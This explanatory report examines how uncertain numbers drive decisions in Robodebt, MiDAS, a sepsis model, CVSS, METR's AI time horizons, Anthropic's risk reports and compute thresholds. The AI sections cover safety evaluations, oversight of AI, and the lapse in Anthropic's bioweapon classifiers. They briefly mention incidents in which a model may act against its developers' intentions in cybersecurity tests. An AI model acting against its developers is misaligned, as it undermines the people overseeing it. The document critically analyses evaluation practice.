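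Fraud requires that the claimant intended to mislead, and a discrepancy between two records shows only that they disagree. An unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of intent, particularly when the agency had posted it to an online account that the person no longer used. The program's decisions did not preserve the distinction between a discrepancy and fraud. An automatic finding had the same legal effect as one made by an examiner, so claimants faced repayment and a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount.

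Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them had found the system wrong 93% of the time. The review covered about 22,000 cases that the program had decided alone. A wider review, which the agency finished in 2017, found error rates of 85% for about 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% for about 22,500 in which an employee had played some part.

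The 93% figure therefore slightly overstated the error rate for the automated cases as a whole, and it did not apply to every finding. The error rate was still 44% when employees were involved, so having a person somewhere in the process was poor protection. The lower rate doesn't prove that employees halved the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of case. All these rates cover only people whom the agency had found to have committed fraud, so they don't measure how much real fraud it missed.

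Claimants' lawyers, who began to see many similar cases, and a 2015 federal lawsuit brought the errors to light. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings that year. It refunded about $21 million, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. In 2023, the agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated" computer system (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*).

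### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing would give 0.5.

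Epic's figure depended on which patients it counted as having sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said the company's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which were too imprecise to matter much to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score after the order may add little.

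A nurse who received an alert could not see either point. Hospitals could have found the weakness by comparing the scores with their own patients' outcomes. However, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly install such tools without making this comparison.

The first large independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis as defined by clinical criteria. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged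 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic disputed the study at the time (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Later work supported the concern about antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data collected before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so neither the Michigan figure nor Epic's holds for every hospital. These studies counted missed cases and false alarms but did not establish how many patients were harmed, and doctors may have recognised many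 of the missed cases themselves.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

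| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. But a threshold that works at one site may fail at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

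The 60% figure doesn't cover all sepsis patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to about 42% of all cases. Doctors may not need a prediction for someone who arrives visibly septic, but a manager who read "60% sensitivity" would probably assume it covered everyone.

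Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for over five months without showing the scores to doctors, a precaution that earlier adopters had often skipped. The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. They warned that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. At a threshold of 9, chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases under one definition, and about 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

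In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second.

### A licence-plate reader with two accuracy figures

Police in Roseville, California, used Flock Safety cameras that read number plates and send an alert when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles. Flock reports 96% accuracy under optimal conditions. A Business Insider investigation, summarised in Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts sent to Roseville police over two years. This evidence comes from journalism rather than an audit or a court finding, so it carries less weight than the other cases.

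Forrester, a research company, treats the contrast as evidence that Flock's figure did not hold up in real use. That may be true, but both numbers could be correct, because one covers all plates and the other covers only alerts. For example, cameras might read 100,000 plates, of which 10 belong to wanted vehicles, and misread 4% of them. If 25 of the 4,000 misread plates happen to match an entry on the list, and the cameras read all 10 wanted plates correctly, then 25 of the 35 alerts, or 71%, are false. A police force needs to know the error rate among alerts, which a figure for all plates does not provide.

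Roseville already required officers to verify an alert before acting. According to Forrester, a dispatch supervisor had become used to one recurring false match and staff had memorised it, but nobody reported it as a fault.

### CVSS and the cut-off at 7.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw and what damage would follow, and a formula converts the answers into a base score. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is

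Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Base score = Impact + Exploitability

with the total capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal. AV, AC, PR and UI are weights for the attacker's route, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. C, I and A are weights for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If there is no impact, the score is zero.

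A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data but not alter it scores 7.5 if the attack works without a user's help and 6.5 if a user has to click on something first. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high", so this one difference can decide whether the flaw falls under a rule for serious vulnerabilities.

Many organisations have rules based on the severity scores of security flaws. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to repair high-severity flaws in internet-facing systems within 30 days and critical ones within 15. The payment-card industry sets a lower threshold, and a merchant fails its external security scan if any flaw scores 4.0 or more.

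Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected in *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring and colleagues, 2018) that nobody had justified the CVSS formula. Analysts answer its questions with rankings, such as "low" and "high", which the formula multiplies and adds as though they were measured quantities. Analysts also disagree about the answers. The paper cited an experiment in which more than half of the participants were not consistently accurate to within a four-point range, which is wider than the high and critical bands combined. The researchers later developed an alternative that uses a decision tree to recommend an action instead of giving a score.

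FIRST's specification for version 3.1 does explain where the formula came from. A working group assigned severity levels to real vulnerabilities and, with the consultancy Deloitte, adjusted the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted differences of up to 0.5, so a flaw it considered high could score from 6.6 to 9.3. This is a sensible way to summarise expert opinion, but the cut-off at 7.0 falls within the formula's margin of error. FIRST also replied that CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not the risk it poses to a particular organisation, and that nobody should set priorities by the base score alone.

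FIRST also publishes a separate system for predicting which flaws attackers will use, and we can use data in its documentation to compare the 7.0 rule with later events. The data cover about 139,000 vulnerabilities as of October 2023, of which attackers tried to exploit some 3,900 over the next month. Patching everything scored 7.0 or more would have meant fixing about 80,000 vulnerabilities. This would have covered 82% of the ones attackers tried to exploit, but attackers tried to exploit only 4% of those 80,000, compared with 2.8% if a team had picked vulnerabilities at random.

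So the cut-off directed most of the work to flaws that nobody attacked that month. Some of that work may still have been worthwhile, since attackers can exploit an old flaw later. The comparison does not measure how many break-ins happened because a team was busy with the wrong repairs, and for CVSS, unlike Robodebt, no official body has totalled the damage. In 2021 the US agency added to its 2019 order a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The deadlines for repairing those flaws do not depend on the CVSS score.

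Version 4, released in November 2023, replaced the formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare their severity. It used these comparisons to rank the groups and spread them over the same scale from 0 to 10. This addresses the complaint about multiplying rankings, but the scores are still based on expert opinion about severity, not on records of attacks or losses.

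The new version of CVSS also changed the score's name to show what went into it. CVSS-B uses only the base questions, CVSS-BT adds information about current threats, and CVSS-BTE also takes account of the organisation's own systems. The name is a simple status flag that shows whether anyone has considered local conditions, but not whether 7.0 is the right cut-off for a security team. A patching rule that checks only whether the number is at least 7.0 doesn't use the flag.

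### Where a status flag could have changed the outcome

All four main cases involved false precision, but it was rarely the only fault, and describing the scores better would not have fixed the other faults.

| Case | What people treated as firmer than its evidence | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt calculated from averaged income | No legal basis, deception by officials, software errors that counted some earnings twice |
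| MiDAS | A finding of fraud based on a discrepancy | No proof of intent, notices that people never saw |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | An AUC measured against billing codes | Inputs that reflected doctors' existing suspicions |
| CVSS | A score to one decimal place with a tolerance of 0.5 | Use of a severity score as a measure of risk |

Medical models may also be biased between groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for such bias in the second version of the sepsis model and found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major separate differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

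A flag would probably have done the most good with the sepsis model. Hospitals had no reason to want a poor predictor, and a notice such as "validated against billing codes; not tested at this hospital" would have made it obvious that they should test the model locally. Mass General Brigham's silent trial shows that a hospital can do this before any patient depends on the result. Some organisations kept the first version after 2021, which is a reason for caution about how much a flag would have helped, although some of them may have tested it locally and found that it worked well enough.

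Security teams that use CVSS could improve their patching rule by sending any flaw that scores between 6.5 and 7.5 to an analyst, or checking whether attackers are using it, before setting a deadline. FIRST had already published the 0.5 tolerance and the warning about risk, but organisations kept the simple cut-off, partly because an auditor can easily check whether a team followed it.

MiDAS needed a label, such as "discrepancy found; intent not established", that blocked the software from issuing a fraud finding. The label alone would have achieved nothing in the fully automated cases, because no employee read the file, but a block would have stopped those cases from going ahead. The 44% error rate in cases with some human involvement suggests that employees would also have needed instructions on what evidence of intent to look for.

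Robodebt already had the equivalent of a flag in the guidelines, the legal advice and the February minute. Those who wanted the scheme had strong reasons to remove it. Most of the promised savings depended on raising debts without staff, so sending every averaged case to an officer would have defeated the purpose. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns of a milder form of the same pressure, in which organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when an assessment leaves room for discretion.

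The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended making such warnings harder to remove. It said that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go with the proposal to other agencies and Cabinet ministers, and that the departments should give the finance department the basis and data sources for their assumptions. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine business rules and algorithms. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process. In 2015, an official could hide the 2014 advice by leaving averaging out of the proposal. Under the new rules, the official would have to withhold a document that other departments expect to receive.

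## Documented cases: evaluations and thresholds for advanced AI models

The organisations that measure advanced AI models often publish the weaknesses of their own numbers. METR, a nonprofit that tests what such models can do, gives a wide interval with its best-known estimate, and Anthropic has disclosed that one of its safety thresholds rested on an employee's judgement. These disclosures were public, unlike the warning about Robodebt, but that does not mean the people using the numbers acted on them.

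### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

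METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

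T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. With β at about 0.6, close to the fit for that model, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or roughly 1.2 hours. The model would therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person that long.

To get an interval, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts many times, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the test. It does not account for errors in the human completion times assigned to tasks or in the fitting code, and METR has since found evidence of both.

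### Three estimates for Claude Opus 4.5

METR added Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, to its page in December 2025. In January it published two new estimates, one after changing only the software that runs the tests and the other after also enlarging the task set.

| What METR used | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks and software | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
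| Original tasks, new software | 4 h 30 min | 1 h 46 min to 20 h 58 min |
| Enlarged task set, new software | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision, and admitted having no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author also corrected other misreadings. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A 50% horizon of several hours does not mean a company can hand every shorter task to the model, since some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon with its current tests. Doing so would take about 300 varied tasks in each length range, and if 2% of them were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon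 of zero.

METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This brought the top of the interval down from over 20 hours to about 12. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. It later compared estimates with measured times on tasks where it had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 8 hours might take 2 hours or 32. The resampling treats every listed time as exact, so the narrower interval does not reflect this uncertainty. When METR made a rough adjustment for it, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out that the noise had made no difference.

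The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to discourage extreme values. METR's code penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model fails few of the tasks in the set, so there is little data on where its curve should cross 50%. A shallower curve crosses later, so the penalty lengthened the strongest models' horizons. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

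That change is small compared with intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction, but it prompted METR to test its other choices. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered it by up to 35%. Most of these results still fell within the published interval, and METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

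On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In March the suite had contained no task longer than 30 hours. The 16-hour limit appears next to the numbers it applies to, where readers will see it. METR both published the status of its measure and acted on it, by adding long tasks, correcting the code and marking where the results stop being reliable. Its dated change log is less helpful than it could be, because the 3 March entry includes the mistake but not its size, which readers have to find in a separate analysis.

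An old figure can also remain on a website that has published a revised one. In August 2026, METR's FAQ still listed a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with no interval. METR had re-estimated it in January at 3 hours 34 minutes, with an interval from just under 2 hours to 8 hours. The older number is harmless there because it only illustrates what a horizon means, but someone could easily quote it as current.

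### Forecasts built on the time horizon

METR argues in its note that the exact horizon of any one model matters less than the trend across many. In the original study, horizons doubled every six to seven months, across tasks lasting from seconds to many hours. If all the human times were 30% too long, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would not change. This is a good reason to publish on limited evidence. METR also had a practical reason, because building tasks and paying experts to attempt them was so expensive that the team did only as much work as a sufficiently robust result required.

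The trend is also uncertain. The enlarged task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with an interval from 107 to 161. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the old and new trends measure slightly different things.

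*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after this update, opens by stating that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and that this suggests artificial general intelligence may arrive soon, with a median of three years. The opening summary gives no interval for the growth rate. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 corresponds to growth of about 5 to 11 times a year, with a central estimate of 7. METR published no interval for the trend since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, which corresponds to growth of about 17 times a year. Tenfold is a defensible round number, but the summary does not show that moving the starting date from 2023 to 2024 changes the rate from 7 to 17.

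The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, depends on the time horizon in a different way. According to METR's note, one parameter controls how quickly the time horizon's growth speeds up, and changing it can move the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on this parameter. A forecaster who copied the interval for Opus 4.5 into the model would still have left out most of the uncertainty.

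The note itself quotes the full interval alongside the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, and stresses that METR means those error bars seriously. Keeping the interval would matter more in a rule than in a forecast. Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 8 hours. Both the first and the last interval for Opus 4.5 include 8 hours, so a rule based only on the point estimate would exempt the model even though the measurement could not show whether its horizon was above or below the threshold.

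### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models. One risk they cover is automated research, in which AI does so much of the work of developing new technology, including new AI, that progress outpaces people's ability to manage it. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated this risk as "very low" because Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could not do that work.

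Anthropic had tests meant to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but they were nearly too easy for the model. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic considered a score below 0.6 enough to rule this out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the threshold was based on the test designer's judgement. On another set, the model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks. Passing the threshold did not prove that the model could replace a researcher, but it meant the test could no longer rule that out, so Anthropic needed other evidence.

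Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. The report states that none of them thought it did. They said that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks alone and lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much the model increased productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that they were doing very different work or judging the gains very differently.

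METR, which had access to some unpublished material, agrees in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but finds the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Its main objection is that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, though a 40% chance is not very low.

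Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which had seen only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But following up only on answers that implied high risk can only lower the total. If one of the other 11 had misread the question and answered too low, the follow-up would not have caught the error.

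One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR wrote that the accurate result was 15 participants who put the chance below 50% and one who had not directly answered. The survey's wording also favoured a low answer. Its title and first line stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether it could rule out a higher danger level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its own trials, METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

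METR also questioned how the report inferred the risk from the survey. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously, and the report's argument did not cover it.

METR relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the public's months of using Opus 4.6 with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The correct conclusion is therefore not evidence that the survey was well calibrated.

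METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The second dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. The corrections would state that one respondent had not directly answered and add the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in tools. METR kept its other objections because rewording the report could not change the options that staff had been given. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1%" next time. Anthropic did not redact anything, although the terms of the pilot gave it a right to veto publication. METR hopes to remove that right in future.

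According to METR, Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. The Risk Report's summary of the survey, published the same month, omitted this part of the calibration status and gave the result as "none of the participants". The summary did give the sample size and note that some respondents had used earlier versions of the model.

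A table on biological weapons in the same report shows how easily such a note can be lost. The column for Opus 4.6 reports a trial in which people with access to a model wrote plans for acquiring a weapon. They scored 63%, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet, an uplift of 2.53 times against a threshold of 2.8. According to a note underneath, Anthropic ran this trial with the older Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat it with Opus 4.6. Anyone who copied the row without the note would wrongly attribute the figure to Opus 4.6. This mattered less than it might have because Anthropic already applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4.6. It had adopted them for Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the need for them.

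### Anthropic's later judgements

Anthropic went on to release several stronger models in 2026, and its confidence in its judgements about automated research declined.

| Date | Model | Judgement on automated research | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk "very low" | Harder to demonstrate with concrete tests |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cannot replace its researchers | Less confidence than for any earlier model |
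| August | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Cannot replace its whole research staff | Less confidence than in earlier reports |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Risk "low" | Well below its researchers; METR's tests consistent with this |

The April entry comes from *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. The August entry comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the results cannot distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

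Anthropic had by then built a harder test, CoBench. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz (2026) says it measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

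The 85% threshold is provisional. Nobody could have validated it yet, because no model has replaced Anthropic's researchers and so there is no score from such a model to compare it with. The threshold also applies only to a particular set of problems. Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so 62.8% is a share of the harder problems only. If Anthropic put the easier ones back, every score would probably rise and the threshold would have to change too. A record of the threshold should therefore name the version of the test.

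The August report gives a second threshold, which is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic describes this as a possible early warning, not proof that the danger has arrived. Applying the threshold requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic believed AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of two.

The report also reworded the definitions of two thresholds. Mowshowitz found the new definition for automated research harder to parse but acceptable, and the one for new biological weapons too narrow. He accepts that a company may need to relax a rule when it has good evidence, but objects that companies change their rules too readily, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold. If a threshold's definition changes between two reports, readers cannot compare a "below the threshold" result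 in one with the same result in the other.

Risk labels can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that the company continues to assess the risk from automated research as low. Its February report gave a headline verdict of "very low", although one passage also called the risk "low for the time being". Readers cannot tell from these labels whether Anthropic had become more worried or was using the words loosely. Anthropic was clearer about the separate risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It stated that it had moved that assessment from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

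Mowshowitz notes that the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August report retroactively changed a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same section disclosed a failure to run blocking classifiers on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models for eleven months, until April 2026. The February report had listed real-time classifiers among the protections. Reopening an old verdict is unusual, and it gives anyone who relied on the original rating a reason to reexamine it.

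The argument continued into November. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Four days later, Anthropic announced its next models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion of the new verdict on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the automated research risk.

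Anthropic's main reason for making decisions on weak evidence is that its models improved faster than it could build tests for them. It had warned in February that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". It also argues that the benefits of its work outweigh the downsides because the work keeps the company in a position to do good, which implies that waiting for better evidence would have a downside too. This argument has some merit, but it also gives the company an interest in concluding that it should go ahead. METR's review of the February evidence came months after the model's release.

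Anthropic made some use of the calibration status of its evidence. It built CoBench when the old tests stopped working, and raised its estimate of misalignment risk because it had become less certain. But it acknowledged several times that its confidence in its verdict on automated research was falling, without saying how far it would have to fall to change the verdict.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

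Policymakers needed a way to identify the most capable models before anyone had agreed on how to test them, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

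For most language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays below the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses it. Nobody would expect the extra text to make the model suddenly dangerous.

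Both numbers were chosen, not derived from a study that measured harm at different levels of compute. The European Commission explained in December 2023 that 10^25 captured the most advanced models then available, which it took to be OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure was above the public estimates for any model that existed at the time, so it was aimed at the next generation. Compute is a practical measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, but can test capabilities only once they have a model. It is also harder to dispute than a benchmark score.

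The numbers in these laws were explicitly temporary. The AI Act's preamble calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with capability benchmarks. The executive order's figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions.

The European law makes some allowance for that provisional status. A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission but can argue that the model exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so errors can be corrected in both directions, and it can change the number without new legislation. It is less clear whether the threshold still serves its original purpose. It was meant to single out one or two models, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than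 30 above it.

In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the interim figure with a final rule. Later that year, California used the same figure, 10^26, to define a "frontier model" in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and included compute used for later fine-tuning in the total. From 2027, a state department must review the definition every year and recommend changes, but the figure continues to apply unless the legislature changes it. Anthropic's September system card lists both the California law and the EU's code of practice among the rules that its compliance framework covers.

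### AgentCity's 30 scenarios

*AgentCity* (April 2026) includes an automated adjudicator that makes rulings by applying numerical cut-offs. According to an appendix, these cut-offs were set using 30 labelled scenarios. Unlike Anthropic's 85% mark, they can already be tested against known answers, and a reader can work out how much 30 scenarios could establish.

Suppose the adjudicator ruled correctly on 30 new scenarios drawn at random from the cases it will meet. Its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a program with that error rate would get 30 in a row right about 5% of the time. If 15 of the scenarios called for a penalty and 15 did not, the corresponding limit for each kind of mistake would be about 18%. The original 30 scenarios are weaker evidence than 30 new ones would be, because people who choose cut-offs to suit a set of cases tend to get good results on those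 same cases. A fair test needs scenarios that played no part in the choice.

The appendix records the calibration status of the cut-offs, which may be enough for a research prototype, but a developer can easily copy the cut-offs into another system without the appendix. Before using the cut-offs to penalise real users, the developer would need to label a few hundred cases from its own service and check the rulings against those labels.

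## Carrying numerical uncertainty through to a pass or fail

In the invented release gate, an AI grader flagged 32 of 400 answers as harmful, which is 8% against a limit of 5%. The developer had tested the grader on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. Suppose it flagged 80 of the harmful ones, a sensitivity of 0.80, and left 95 of the harmless ones unflagged, a specificity of 0.95. Correcting for the grader's errors lowers the 8% to 4%, and the model passes. If the grader had left 97 harmless answers unflagged, the corrected rate would have been 6.5%, and the model would have failed. Two labelled answers can therefore change the release decision, so the developer needs to know how uncertain the 4% is.

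### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Most measured results depend on several inputs, so that y = f(x₁, …, x_N). The standard rule for carrying the inputs' uncertainty through to the result comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists know as the GUM:

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of the input xᵢ, expressed as a standard deviation. The coefficient cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ. An input therefore adds more to the uncertainty in y when it is more uncertain or when y is more sensitive to it.

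The second sum contains the covariances u(xᵢ, xⱼ), which are zero when the errors in the inputs are unrelated. The GUM shows why they matter with an example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total, but the correct figure is 1 ohm because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction.

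A developer makes the same mistake if it uses one grader for ten categories of harm, averages the results, and treats the grader's errors in each category as independent. If uncertainty about the grader contributes 2.8 percentage points to each category, assuming independence reduces its contribution to the average to 0.9 points. The correct contribution is still 2.8 points, because the grader's error is common to all ten categories.

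The law also works for inputs that nobody has data on. If an expert can say only that a grader's specificity lies between 0.93 and 0.97, with no value in that range more likely than another, its uncertainty under the GUM is half the width of the range divided by √3, or 0.012. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) calls an uncertainty from statistical analysis of data Type A and any other kind Type B. Both enter the formula in the same way, but a Type B figure is only as reliable as the judgement behind it.

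The GUM advises against widening an interval to allow for an error whose size is known. Except in special circumstances, the analyst should correct the error and then work out the uncertainty of the corrected result. So the developer should correct the raw 8% rather than report it with a generous margin.

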